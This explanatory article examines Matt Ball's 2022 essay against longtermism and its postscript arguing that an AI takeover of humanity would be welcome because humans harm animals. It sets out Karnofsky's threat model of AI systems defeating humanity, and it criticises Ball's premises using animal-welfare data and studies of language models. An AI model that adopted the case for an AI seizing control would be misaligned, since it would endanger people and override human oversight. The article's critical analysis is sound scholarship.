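# Matt Ball's argument that an AI takeover of humanity could be welcome

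## What does Matt Ball's post say, and where did it come from?

"Against longtermism: I welcome our robot overlords, and you should too!" is an essay that the American animal advocate Matt Ball posted in July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many people in the movement are longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority. Ball spends most of the essay arguing that they are wrong. In a short postscript, he argues that an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, would probably be an improvement, because humans cause most of the world's unnecessary suffering.

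The title comes from the postscript, but the two parts of the post are logically independent. A reader could find the longtermists' arithmetic absurd and still want humanity to survive, or accept the arithmetic and conclude that a future full of humans should be prevented because of how humans treat animals. Ball connects the two parts by refusing to assume that humanity's continued existence is good, a point he makes near the start and returns to at the end.

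### The author, the book and the Forum

Ball and Jack Norris founded the advocacy group Vegan Outreach in 1993. Its activists have handed out millions of booklets, according to Ball's publisher, Lantern Publishing & Media. Ball later co-founded One Step for Animals, a charity that asks people to begin by giving up chicken, and was its president when he wrote the essay.

The essay is a chapter of his memoir, *Losing My Religions*, which follows 31 days of travel in May 2022 and mixes his life story with opinion pieces. Ball (2022), in *Big News*, wrote on his blog on 12 June that the draft was complete, and in the draft cover text called himself a "hated and hunted former vegan". He posted the chapter on the Forum on 2 July Universal Time, which was still the evening of 1 July at his home in Tucson. The bookseller's record, Readings' *Losing My Religions* (2022), dates the 524-page paperback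 to 1 October and lists One Step for Animals as the publisher. The post now opens with a line saying that the book is available, which Ball probably added that autumn.

The post drew little notice on the forum, with a score of 6 and six comments, one of them Ball's own. Two days earlier, Jacy (2022) had raised doubts about the value of humanity's future on the same site, in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, and that post drew 145 points and well over a hundred comments, so the topic alone does not explain the weak response to Ball. His tone may have put readers off (he writes of "quadzillions of happy robots"), and he declined to debate. When one commenter doubted his good faith and asked whether his view would permit killing everyone, Ball replied that this was why he would not be engaging with comments, and he left the other objections unanswered.

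It is less clear whether Ball entered the essay in that summer's contest for criticism of EA. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered $100,000 in prizes and said the judges would consider any Forum post whose author tagged it with the contest's topic by 1 September. The tag's page, EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022), lists Ball's post, so the judges probably did consider it. But the page does not show who added the tag or when, and the same tag appears on posts from 2024 and 2025 that cannot have been entries. Ball does not mention the contest in the essay. The organisers received 341 submissions and gave prizes to 31, none of them his.

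### What longtermists multiply

Longtermism has a weaker and a stronger form. Ball attacks the strong form, which makes the far future the chief moral priority, although he writes as if every longtermist held it. Its best-known academic defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Two months before Ball's post, Thornley (2022) summarised it for readers outside philosophy in *Paper summary*. The argument is roughly as follows. Vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now, and their welfare counts as much as ours. Some things we can do today, such as lowering the chance of extinction, change the odds of that future going well. Even a slight change in those odds, affecting so many lives, is worth more than the best anyone can do for people now.

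"Worth more" here means having a higher expected value. To find an action's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose one programme is certain to save 100 lives and another has a one in a million chance of saving a billion. The first has an expected value of 100 lives and the second of 1,000, so a person who goes by expected value picks the second, though it will almost certainly save no one.

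When a calculation includes a large enough future, very small probabilities begin to dominate the result. The figure that matters for Ball's essay comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). He estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. Most of those lives would be digital, and these digital lives are the happy robots in Ball's essay.

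Ball rejects two of the calculation's assumptions before doing the multiplication. He does not believe that one individual's happiness always offsets another's suffering, so a large total of future joy does not automatically outweigh present pain. He also thinks that effective altruists favour humanity's survival out of bias, because they tend to be well-off people who like being alive. He recommends *The Killing Fields*, a film about the Cambodian genocide, and *Night*, Elie Wiesel's account of the Nazi camps, to anyone who thinks the matter is settled. The examples that follow are meant to show readers who accept both assumptions what the arithmetic implies.

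### The longtermist of 1938

The first example is a longtermist in 1938 who knows what is happening in Nazi Germany and has a chance to influence public opinion and policy. In Ball's account, the longtermist declines, reasoning that an asteroid might hit the Earth someday and that any chance of protecting a future of quadzillions by studying asteroids outweighs the concentration camps. Ball adds that longtermists ought to look fondly on the Second World War because it never threatened extinction and it sped up rocketry and computing.

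One commenter answered that a longtermist in 1938 may well have decided to oppose Nazism for longtermist reasons. Failing to oppose it would have raised the chance of a long-lasting totalitarian state with no interest in the welfare of sentient beings (those whose experiences can feel good or bad). This correctly describes what longtermists believe. A Nazi order that never ended would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, which meets the standard definition of an existential catastrophe. The odds also favour the commenter, since asteroid strikes large enough to end humanity come many millions of years apart and nobody in 1938 could have deflected one, whereas the war was a year away. Longtermists also have a reason not to look fondly on that war, because it produced the atomic bomb, which they count among the dangers.

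The reply does not fully answer Ball's example, though. The commenter's longtermist opposes Nazism because of what it might have done to later centuries, and the murder of six million Jews itself adds almost nothing to the calculation. If the regime were certain to fall within ten years and leave no lasting trace, the calculation would again favour the asteroids. Many longtermists would reject that conclusion because they also recognise duties that do not depend on any calculation. Ball's portrait fits only people who recognise no such duties, and he offers no evidence of how many there are.

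### The wizard's ten dollars

Ball takes his second example from the journalist Dylan Matthews's Vox article about an EA conference at Google's campus in Mountain View. The article's opening, reposted in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), dates the conference to the weekend of 31 July to 2 August 2015. Ball had already copied the passages onto his blog a year before the Forum post, in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021).

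People at the conference kept telling Matthews that even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI matters more than global poverty, because 10^52 future people may depend on it. Matthews objected that this logic would justify almost anything. He gave the example of a wizard who says humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if the chance that he is right is only 0.00000000000000001 percent, Matthews wrote, by this logic you should pay, because in expectation you are saving 10^32 lives.

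The sum is easy to check. The percentage has sixteen zeros after the decimal point and then a 1, so it is 10^-17 percent. One percent is a hundredth, which makes the probability 10^-19. Then:

10^-19 × 10^52 = 10^33 lives

The article's figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten, probably because Matthews dropped a zero. Elsewhere in the article, he quotes Bostrom on the value of cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That is 10^-18 percent, or a probability of 10^-20, and 10^-20 times 10^52 does give 10^32. But when Matthews wrote Bostrom's phrase out in digits, he used the same string as for the wizard, which is one zero short. Ball copied the passage with the error, which doesn't affect the argument. Even if the wizard were a billion billion times less likely to be telling the truth, the calculation would still give 10^15 lives for $10,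 thousands of times more people than have ever lived.

Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a stranger in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal multiplies the probability by the payoff and hands it over. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story as a dialogue. Almost everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, including people who work on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of these people, coined the name. He meant the case as an example of a fallacy and has said that people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts.

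That is also the main reply to Matthews. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made it within days of the article, in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He wrote that the AI risk movement generally agrees that the mugging argument is shaky, does not depend on it and seldom uses it. Most of his post deals with Matthews's further claim that nobody can tell whether a donation cuts the odds of doom by 10^-17 or by 10^-66. Alexander thought the smaller number ridiculous. He imagined a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb, a tied election between Trump and Sanders and two lottery wins in a row all befalling one researcher at the crucial second. He put the odds of this at about 10^-65, ten times higher than the figure Matthews had treated as plausible. He thought that people may have to invent their probabilities, but can still check that they are believable.

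This answers the 10^-66 case. It is a weaker answer to the wizard, whose probability of 10^-19 is small but not absurd, and Alexander offers no rule for when to stop multiplying. His first point, if true, saves the case for work on AI risk. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is one in ten. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 800 million expected deaths without counting future people, and the wizard case has no comparable figure. The dispute is then about two empirical questions: how large the risk is, and how much a given donor or researcher can reduce it. Ball does not address them. He argues against the people Matthews met in 2015, who did say that an infinitesimal chance was enough.

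Alexander also warned that if you may add zeros whenever a calculation offends your intuition, you lose all of EA's surprising conclusions, including that a person who wants to reduce suffering should focus "almost obsessively on chickens". This applies to Ball more than to most critics because, as he says in the essay, his own charity came out of such a calculation. He doesn't object to weighing a problem's scale, neglectedness and tractability (its size, how few people work on it, and how easily they can make progress), only to taking the result literally and letting it settle everything.

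### Not knowing which way an action will push

Ball's next objection, which would hold even if the probabilities were reasonably high, is that nobody can know whether work aimed at the far future will do more good than harm. He calls this sign uncertainty, or cluelessness, and gives two examples. One is that efforts to slow AI development in the United States, to give researchers time to learn how to make AI systems pursue their makers' intended goals, might let an unfettered totalitarian AI from China arrive first and pre-empt all the others. The other is that effective altruists who talk about engineered pandemics might give the idea to somebody like Crake, the scientist in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who releases a virus to wipe out humanity.

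Both dangers are real, but they are odd examples of cluelessness. Ball can explain how each plan would backfire, and anyone who can do that can estimate how likely it is, weigh it against the benefit and change the plan, for example by keeping quiet about the details of dangerous viruses. Greaves and MacAskill make the general version of this reply. Their claim is about expected value, so not knowing how things will turn out doesn't refute it. A critic has to show that the evidence gives no reason to expect more good than harm.

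The problem is harder when nobody can name the effects. After the book came out, Ball (2022) shared a passage by Ben Chugg, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, in *More Against Longtermism*. Chugg asks what a person in 1900 could have done to steer the present without foreseeing the First World War, Einstein's physics, the atomic bomb or the internet. He argues that nobody can foresee such things even a century ahead, and that longtermists deal with spans thousands of times longer. As Ball noted, his own argument is different. He worries that people who try to steer the distant future may make things worse, whereas Chugg worries that nobody can steer it.

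Every action has unforeseeable effects, including the ones Ball recommends, which is a problem for his argument. A child saved from malaria has descendants, and nobody can trace what they will do over ten thousand years. Ball responds by quoting Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds EA causes. Berger accepts that we cannot predict the effects of what we do and finds this a frightening thought for a utilitarian, but he concludes that "basically ignoring it" and keeping one's everyday moral concerns seems about right. This is a sensible way to live, but as an argument against longtermists it needs a reason why people may ignore the unknown effects of a bed net but not those of research on AI. The natural reason is that the bed net does a known good straight away, whatever happens later, while the research has little benefit apart from its distant effects.

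In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), Christian Tarsney, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined how much the lack of foresight matters. He built two simple models that compare longtermist projects with near-term ones and assume that the more distant future is harder to influence. He found that people who simply maximise expected value, and do not mind basing their choices on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs, should remain longtermists. But on some plausible assumptions about the world, longtermist projects owe most of their advantage to those tiny chances.

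This joins two objections that Ball's essay keeps apart. A longtermist can answer the wizard by saying that the probabilities are not tiny, and can answer the charge of cluelessness by saying that the future is so big that even a faint, unreliable influence on it matters a great deal. Giving both answers at once is harder. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness and the reliance on tiny probabilities among the weakest points in their own case.

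### Electrons and missionaries

For readers still inclined to trust the numbers, Ball quotes "Every moment of an electron's existence is suffering", an April Fools' post by Forum user D0TheMath. D0TheMath starts from a 1 percent chance that panpsychism (the view that all matter has some form of experience) is true, and calculates that an expected 10^78 electrons are affected. The problem is also neglected, because almost nobody cares about electrons, and tractable, because computers move them around all day, so by the usual tests electrons would matter more than factory farms.

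Ball grants that people can pick the joke apart, starting with its step from experience to pain. Even if electrons feel something, nobody knows whether it is pleasant or what would make it better, so nobody knows whether the enormous number should be positive or negative. That fault is specific to this estimate, and a careful user of expected value would catch it. Ball's real-life case is more troubling. He knew an effective altruist who stopped giving to animal causes and gave to Christian missionaries instead, reasoning that even a small chance of saving a soul has an infinite payoff. The usual defence is that expected value doesn't work with infinities. Any religion with an infinite reward and a non-zero chance of being true gets the same infinite expected value, so the donor can't use the calculation to choose which missionaries to fund. Bostrom's 10^52 is finite and doesn't have that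 defect. But the strong longtermist's reasoning still resembles the donor's mistake, because in both the payoff is so large that the quality of the evidence becomes almost irrelevant.

### The hours spent on the future

Ball ends the argument with a request. He admits that he may be wrong and that smart people think he is. But he would like longtermists to say regularly and openly what their choice costs. To write 80,000 essays about the world 80,000 years from now, he says, is to choose not to help individuals who are suffering terribly today. (The number is a dig at 80,000 Hours, an EA group that gives career advice and takes its name from the length of a working life.)

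A longtermist can accept this without changing their view. The purpose of an expected-value estimate is to compare one use of an hour with another, and an hour spent on chickens is also an hour not spent on the future. In practice, few people base every decision on these estimates. Although Alexander defended the mathematics, he reported in 2015 that he gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and that he could not justify the figure.

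Another commenter, friendlier to Ball, thought the choice was partly a false one. This commenter argued that lower infant mortality brings down birth rates, that families spared a death are healthier and more productive, and that people who are not starving can contribute more to the world. The survivors might be the ones who solve the asteroid problem. The commenter cited Karl Popper, the philosopher who favoured piecemeal improvement over grand plans, for the idea that each secure gain makes the next one easier.

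If that is correct, helping people now also helps the future, and the tradeoff Ball complains of shrinks. Some of it remains, because the comment gives no reason to think that these side effects do as much for the future as work aimed at it directly. The comment also supports Ball with reasoning he does not use. The commenter values saving lives partly for what the survivors will later do for humanity, whereas Ball had written at the start of the chapter that humanity's continuation is not a self-evident good. The day after he finished the chapter, he received by email an essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on how AI could defeat humanity, and he added the postscript.

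## Would the world be better if AI replaced humanity?

The essay Ball received by email was Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky argues only that if AI systems with roughly human abilities joined forces against humanity, they could win. He leaves whether or why they would attack to later posts. By "defeat" he means that we could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which is much worse than being manipulated or misinformed. Much of his case rests on how many AI systems there could be. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could then earn money and buy more computers.

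Karnofsky also considers the objection that an AI victory might be fine, or even good, because AIs have rights too. He allows that they may have rights, and would like a compromise that let both sides coexist, but he does not expect one from AIs that could defeat us entirely. He expects that by default they would run the world according to whatever goals they happen to have, and they might not value beauty or try to prevent suffering.

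Ball's first reaction to the essay was "Good." He points out that humans already enslave, contain and kill billions of sentient beings they consider inferior, so an AI that shared human values would presumably do the same to us. He thinks humanity is itself a ruler that makes no attempt to prevent suffering. He concludes that an AI victory would probably be "a huge improvement."

### The argument in four premises

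The postscript is only a few hundred words long and does not lay out its steps. One of the commenters did so, in three premises and a conclusion. With Ball's claim about bias added, the argument runs:

1. Humans are very bad for other sentient beings.
2. AI can defeat humans.
3. AI would be better for those beings than humans are.
4. Our preference for human survival is a bias, so it gives us no reason to reject the conclusion.

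Conclusion: it would be good if AI defeated humanity.

The second premise adds little to the argument, because whether an AI victory would be good does not depend on whether it is possible. Ball simply accepts Karnofsky's case that it is. The first and third premises are about other sentient beings, but humans are sentient too, so the world would be better only if the animals' gain outweighed what eight billion people would lose. Ball never makes that comparison. He does say that things would be better "on net", which is odd because he doubts that one individual's happiness can offset another's suffering.

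### What humans do to animals

The first premise is the easiest to support. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a yearly compilation of United Nations data, reports that 87.9 billion land animals, most of them chickens, were slaughtered for food in 2024. That is 1.85 percent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. At the 2024 rate, people kill about as many land animals every five weeks as there are humans alive.

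The UN records fish by weight, so Fishcount, a website on fish welfare, estimates their numbers from the tonnage and the typical weight of each species. Its ranges are wide:

| Animals | Period | Killed or caught per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 2024 | 87.9 billion | Faunalytics |
| Farmed fish | 2022 | 133 billion (86–181 billion) | Fishcount |
| Farmed crustaceans | 2022 | 630 billion (310–950 billion) | Fishcount |
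| Wild-caught fish | 2000–2019 average | 1.1–2.2 trillion | Fishcount |

Together these total between 1.6 and 3.4 trillion animals a year, not counting farmed fish that die before slaughter or wild fish thrown back dead.

Deaths are only a rough guide to suffering, because a chicken may suffer for most of its short life while a wild fish lives free until it is caught. It is also less certain that shrimp feel pain than that pigs do. But the premise holds even without the fish and crustaceans. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, put 74 percent of farmed land animals in factory farms. They warn that the data behind this figure are poor, but even half that share would mean tens of billions of animals a year.

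### Which AI would close the farms?

The third premise is much harder to defend. Suppose first that the AI shares human values. Ball argues against Karnofsky that such an AI would treat humans as humans treat animals. But it would presumably treat animals that way too, so the pigs and chickens would gain nothing.

One could reply that Ball confuses human values with human conduct. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat say they oppose cruelty to animals, and an AI that acted on that opposition might well close the farms. But an AI with values that good would be unlikely to kill or enslave people, so the example does not support welcoming humanity's defeat.

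Now suppose that the AI does not share human values and, as Karnofsky fears, cares nothing for suffering. If it killed all humans, animal farming would still end, because AI does not eat and nobody would be left to buy meat or feed the animals. Anthis and Anthis estimate that farms hold about 31 billion land animals at any time. Most of these would die of thirst or hunger, which would be horrible, but farms kill nearly three times as many every year. If the AI instead kept humans in captivity, it would have to feed them, and an indifferent AI would use meat if that was convenient.

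So an indifferent AI could end animal farming by accident, but it might also create new suffering. Jacy Reese Anthis, who also worked on the factory farm estimates, suggests that powerful agents might create sentient workers or experimental subjects, or threaten to torture simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. Some of his examples concern human colonies in space, but an AI that did not care about suffering could have the same uses for such minds. One reason for hope, he writes, is that the builders of digital minds may be able to leave out the capacity to suffer if it turns out not to be useful. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely. Ball's charge of cluelessness therefore applies to his own forecast about a world run by an AI with unknown goals.

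### How current models treat animals

Ball's argument would be much stronger if AI systems tended to care about animals more than people do. Language models learn from human writing, which includes both animal ethics and a great deal of text that takes eating animals for granted, so it is not obvious which attitude they would adopt.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as one praising a new jacket made of pig skin. The models classed 86 percent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They condemned fur (49 percent) more often than meat (28 percent), which roughly matches Western custom. On a standard questionnaire, the models' answers were slightly less speciesist than people's. But when asked to choose between saving one human and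 saving several animals, the models chose the human more often than people do.

Another of their results is relevant to Ball's remark about a "superior" AI. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to favour it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models go by cognitive capacity rather than species. If an AI far more capable than any human ranked beings this way, it could place itself above us, much as Ball predicts, without helping chickens, which would still rank near the bottom.

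Answers to a questionnaire may not predict what a model will do when it has a job to finish. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In Seville, the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent picking at random would have chosen an option harmless to animals 65 percent of the time on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 percent of the time, and the two worst 19 percent. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places, the scores rose by 17 to 77 points. The low scores do not prove indifference, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the request best, so a model that just gave customers what they asked for would have picked it.

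A later experiment avoids much of this problem because nobody asks the models to do harm. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive simulated tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. The standard briefing listed crops, teamwork and morality as the scoring criteria but did not define morality. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 percent of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8 percent. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

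The researchers then removed morality from the briefing. Among the six reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) with usable results under both briefings, the share of animals driven over rose to between 84.6 and 100 percent. Under the first briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 had reasoned that a pig is a living creature and worth 2 units of fuel. Under the second, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

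In both experiments, the models took much better care of animals when a human prompted them to, and after a takeover nobody would be there to prompt them. An AI able to defeat humanity may have different values from models playing a farming game. Still, these results don't support the idea that it would be kinder to animals than we are.

### Animals in the wild

All nine models in the tractor experiment drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Ball also gives wild animals little attention. He mentions them only in a parenthesis, where he writes that anyone who starts "tossing around the numbers of wild animals" is proving his point by missing it. He does not explain this, but he may mean that hunger and predation in nature do not excuse what people do on farms.

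That would be a fair defence of the first premise, which is about the harm that humans cause, but not of the conclusion, which compares the whole world before and after a takeover. Jacy names wild animal suffering and factory farming as the largest sources of harm on Earth today. One argument he lists is that evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness, because it spreads genes even when this makes the animals carrying them miserable. He also gives the counterargument that people may be overestimating the suffering.

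If most wild lives are bad, the end of humanity could make things worse. Pastures and fields would return to forest and scrub and fill with wild animals, and the one species that might someday learn to help them would be gone. If most wild lives are good, the increase in wild animals would be a large gain, and Ball's case would be stronger than he makes it. An AI that stripped the planet for materials would end good and bad wild lives alike. Anyone who says the world would be better after a takeover needs a view on this, and Ball does not offer one.

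### Is the wish to survive a bias?

Along with his charge of bias, Ball claims that people in EA rarely ask whether human survival is good. Jacy had talked to many longtermists about whether humanity's survival and spread into space has positive expected value, and he reported that most of them were explicitly considering the question for the first time.

One reader of Jacy's essay estimated that about 70 percent of the AI risk researchers they had discussed the question with were somewhat familiar with it, though these were a few dozen people who probably thought alike. Another said that "maybe it's okay if everyone dies" was one of the more common first reactions to the subject of existential risk. These are only recollections, but they suggest that Ball overstated how rarely people raised the point, even in 2022. Karnofsky also raises it in his essay, though he answers it in just three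 short bullet points.

A biased belief can also be true, and people can be biased against humanity as well as for it. Jacy notes that the evidence of human harm seems clearest to people who have seen cruelty first-hand through work on human or animal rights. Ball had been doing such work for about thirty years, which may have led him to underrate the good in human lives, just as comfort may lead others to overrate it. People can also object to a takeover without being loyal to their species. Someone who cared equally about a human's pain and a pig's would still have to count the harm of killing, enslaving or imprisoning eight billion people.

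Jacy shares more of Ball's doubts than most longtermists do. When he combined estimates for all the arguments on his list by different methods, the value of human expansion came out highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent and weakly positive 30 percent, though he advises readers to be very skeptical of such numbers. He still doesn't recommend welcoming extinction, but he wants longtermists to shift some resources from preventing it to improving the future, for example by getting people to care about a wider range of beings.

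### Why not a virus?

The commenter who wrote out the premises had also asked the question about killing everyone that made Ball refuse to debate. That question gave engineered viruses as an example, and Ball protested that he had argued for reducing existing suffering, not for killing anyone. The commenter then asked why the premises, if they favoured an AI victory, did not equally favour anything else that would kill every human and leave the other animals alive. The commenter added that the question concerned only the title and the postscript, and that they agreed completely with Ball's case for helping those who are suffering now. Ball did not respond.

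He could reasonably have answered the first question by saying that a person can judge an outcome good without thinking anyone is permitted to bring it about. A family might be better off after a violent father dies, but it does not follow that they are allowed to poison him. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) separates the question of whether human extinction would be good or bad from the question of whether causing it would be right or wrong.

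Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. They disagree mostly about the state. Some philosophers, including Torres with some qualifications, think it adds nothing to the badness of the process. Longtermists usually think it adds an enormous amount, because all future people would be lost. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist, and some of them give a reason close to Ball's, which is that humans harm other living things.

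Most pro-extinctionists still forbid killing. The philosopher David Benatar and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement accept extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Torres names an exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for a small group to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens. The commenter's question was therefore less outlandish than Ball thought. Ball could have answered it by agreeing with the majority that a world without humans would be better for animals, but that nobody may commit murder to bring it about.

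This would clear Ball of advocating mass killing, but it does not justify welcoming an AI takeover. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI kills, enslaves or imprisons everyone. According to Torres, most pro-extinctionists would say that we should do whatever we can to prevent a violent extinction, even though they would prefer what came after it. They could instead welcome an AI that Torres imagines, which persuades everyone by honest argument to have no children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years.

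The commenter's second question, about what makes AI special, is harder to answer. On Ball's premises, a virus that killed only humans would be at least as good an outcome as an AI takeover. It would also close the farms, and it would not leave a powerful system with unknown goals running the planet. Ball would have reason to prefer the AI only if it did something a virus cannot, such as relieve the suffering of wild animals. Other writers have argued that AI minds would be valuable in themselves, but Ball does not. Karnofsky's definition of defeat also covers an AI that takes control without killing anyone, shuts the farms and feeds people on plants. That would be better for humans than the virus and just as good for farmed animals. But only an AI that cared about both would be likely to do it, and Ball gives no reason to expect one.

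## Is the argument consistent with Ball's own ethics?

For most of Ball's career, the claim that things would be better "on net" would have had a clear meaning. In *Letter To a Young Matt Ball* (2009), he wrote that Vegan Outreach chose whichever option would lead to "the least amount of suffering". By that standard, one world is better than another if it contains less total suffering. But while writing *Losing My Religions*, Ball stopped believing in such totals, for reasons he gives in another chapter, "Biting the Philosophical Bullet". His new view makes the postscript hard to interpret.

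### Why Ball stopped adding

Before the book, Ball (2021) wrote in a November blog post that he did not think anyone could "honestly sum across individuals". Yet he admitted in the same post, with a "Hmmmm", that he would let his wife, Anne, stub her toe if it gave a lot of other people incredible pleasure, which is the kind of sum he was rejecting.

Ball found the chapter decisive. According to the summary in his *Where I Part Ways with Most of My Readers + My Doubts* (2025), only an individual's conscious experience matters morally. The sum of everyone's pleasure and pain does not, because nobody experiences it. The individual who is suffering most therefore comes first, no matter how many others are suffering less.

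Ball argues against total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of happiness minus suffering. In *Against Total Utilitarianism* (2023), he imagines that he could avoid a barely noticeable muscle spasm by torturing the actor Jude Law. He says this would be wrong, and would also be wrong for Robert Downey Jr. if he had the same choice. Ball concludes that no number of people with brief spasms could justify the torture, because no single person would feel all of those spasms.

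The first two steps do not establish the conclusion, because each actor alone would be accepting a torture to prevent one spasm, while a trillion people together would be accepting one torture to prevent a trillion spasms. Similarly, it can be reasonable to pay a price for a house that would be unreasonable for a single brick. The argument therefore depends entirely on Ball's last point, that nobody feels the total.

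Ball makes a better argument in *The Philosophical Bullet Bites* (2023). A reader had asked whether he would prefer one individual suffering at level 10 to two. Ball said he would, but only because the thought of two made him suffer more. If you trust that intuition, he argues, you will probably also prefer one person at level 10 to some larger number at 9.9. By the same reasoning, you will prefer one person at 9.9 to a larger number at 9.8, and so on down the scale. If each step takes ten times as many people, then after 99 steps you prefer one person being tortured at level 10 to 10^99 people feeling a twinge at level 0.1.

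Ball avoids this by rejecting the first step. For him, one person at 10 is worse than any number of people at 9.9, which most people would find very hard to accept. A commenter on Ball's *I am always in pain* (2025) suggested stopping further down, at a threshold between pain people can live with and pain they cannot. We could then add up similar agonies without concluding that enough stubbed toes outweigh torture. Awkwardly, a slight difference in pain at the threshold would matter more than any number of people, but Ball's own view implies this at every point on the scale. He replied only that he used to think the same as the commenter, and that writing the chapter had shown him it doesn't work.

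In the same post, Ball says he would rather relieve one person's cluster headache, an attack of extreme pain around one eye, than prevent a trillion people from stubbing their toes. He also says that if he could live again, he would erase a few hours of his worst suffering rather than his daily chronic pain. The fact that people have separate minds does not justify this second choice, because one mind lived through all those years of pain. Ball must also believe that intensity matters more than duration.

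That fact also doesn't show that the worst-off come first. *Is effective altruism fundamentally flawed*, a post on the EA Forum, starts from a similar thought but reaches a different rule. It argues that if Amy, Susie and Bob would each suffer equally, a rescuer who can help either Bob or both women should toss a coin, because neither woman would suffer more than Bob. The post credits the problem and the solution to a 1977 paper by the philosopher John Taurek.

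Ball connects his view with suffering-focused ethics, which gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. People can hold such a view and still think the number of sufferers matters. For example, Magnus Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, puts the interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else, and someone who agrees with him can still think it is worse for two people to be in agony than for one.

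### Daoust's objection

Ball quoted with approval a passage in which the Christian writer C. S. Lewis says there is no such thing as a sum of suffering, and that a million fellow-sufferers add "no more pain". Robert Daoust, who works with an organisation for preventing intense suffering, had sent him the passage. Ball also credited Daoust with the idea that two sufferers involve more badness than one but nothing worse.

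Daoust then commented under the post that he profoundly disagreed with Lewis. He wrote that two occurrences of the same kind of suffering objectively contain more unpleasantness than one. Ball answered, "I don't think I disagree with any of this."

If Ball agrees, he has conceded a lot. Nobody experiences a death toll either, but a toll of two is really higher than a toll of one. He could still say that the larger quantity of suffering exists and has no moral importance, but he would have to explain why, and "nobody feels it" is no longer obviously enough. A month later, in *Ethics and Possibilities* (2023), he returned to the stronger claim that nothing in the physical world corresponds to the sum. He granted that he would prefer fewer sufferers to more, other things being equal, but called this only an "attraction", which cannot be the basis of a fair ethics.

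### What "on net" could mean

If Ball's ethics are right, the postscript cannot mean that AI would reduce total suffering, because he thinks that total is an illusion. It might instead express his attraction to a world with fewer sufferers. But he dismisses the wish for human survival as "just a bias, just an intuition", and he would have to dismiss that attraction too.

Ball may simply have slipped back into his old way of talking, as he does elsewhere in the book. In another chapter, *The End of Veganism*, he writes that "the only thing that matters is how much suffering there is". He also complains there about the number of animals suffering, which he says has risen by many millions because Germans, though they have cut down on meat, eat more factory-farmed animals.

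If numbers do not count, all the animals on farms together give Ball no more reason to welcome AI than one equally miserable pig would. He applies this rule to wild animals in *(Kinda) Against "EA" / Utilitarianism. Definitely Against Big Numbers* (2020), where he compares people who worry about wild animals to someone who sees a child kicking a dog and walks past because there are 100,000 insects around a lake in Siberia. This probably explains his parenthetical remark in the postscript about "tossing around the numbers of wild animals". But a few lines earlier, he appeals to the billions of animals that humans kill.

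The reading that fits his ethics best is that the worst-off individual would suffer less in a world run by AI. This can give very different results from adding. Take three small imaginary worlds, and a scale on which 0 is no suffering and 10 is the worst that anyone suffers at present:

| World | Who lives there | Total suffering | Worst-off individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present world | 10 beings at 10, 90 at 2 | 280 | 10 |
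| Crowded AI world | 1,000 beings at 6 | 6,000 | 6 |
| AI world without farms | 1 mind at 10.1, 99 beings at 1 | 109.1 | 10.1 |

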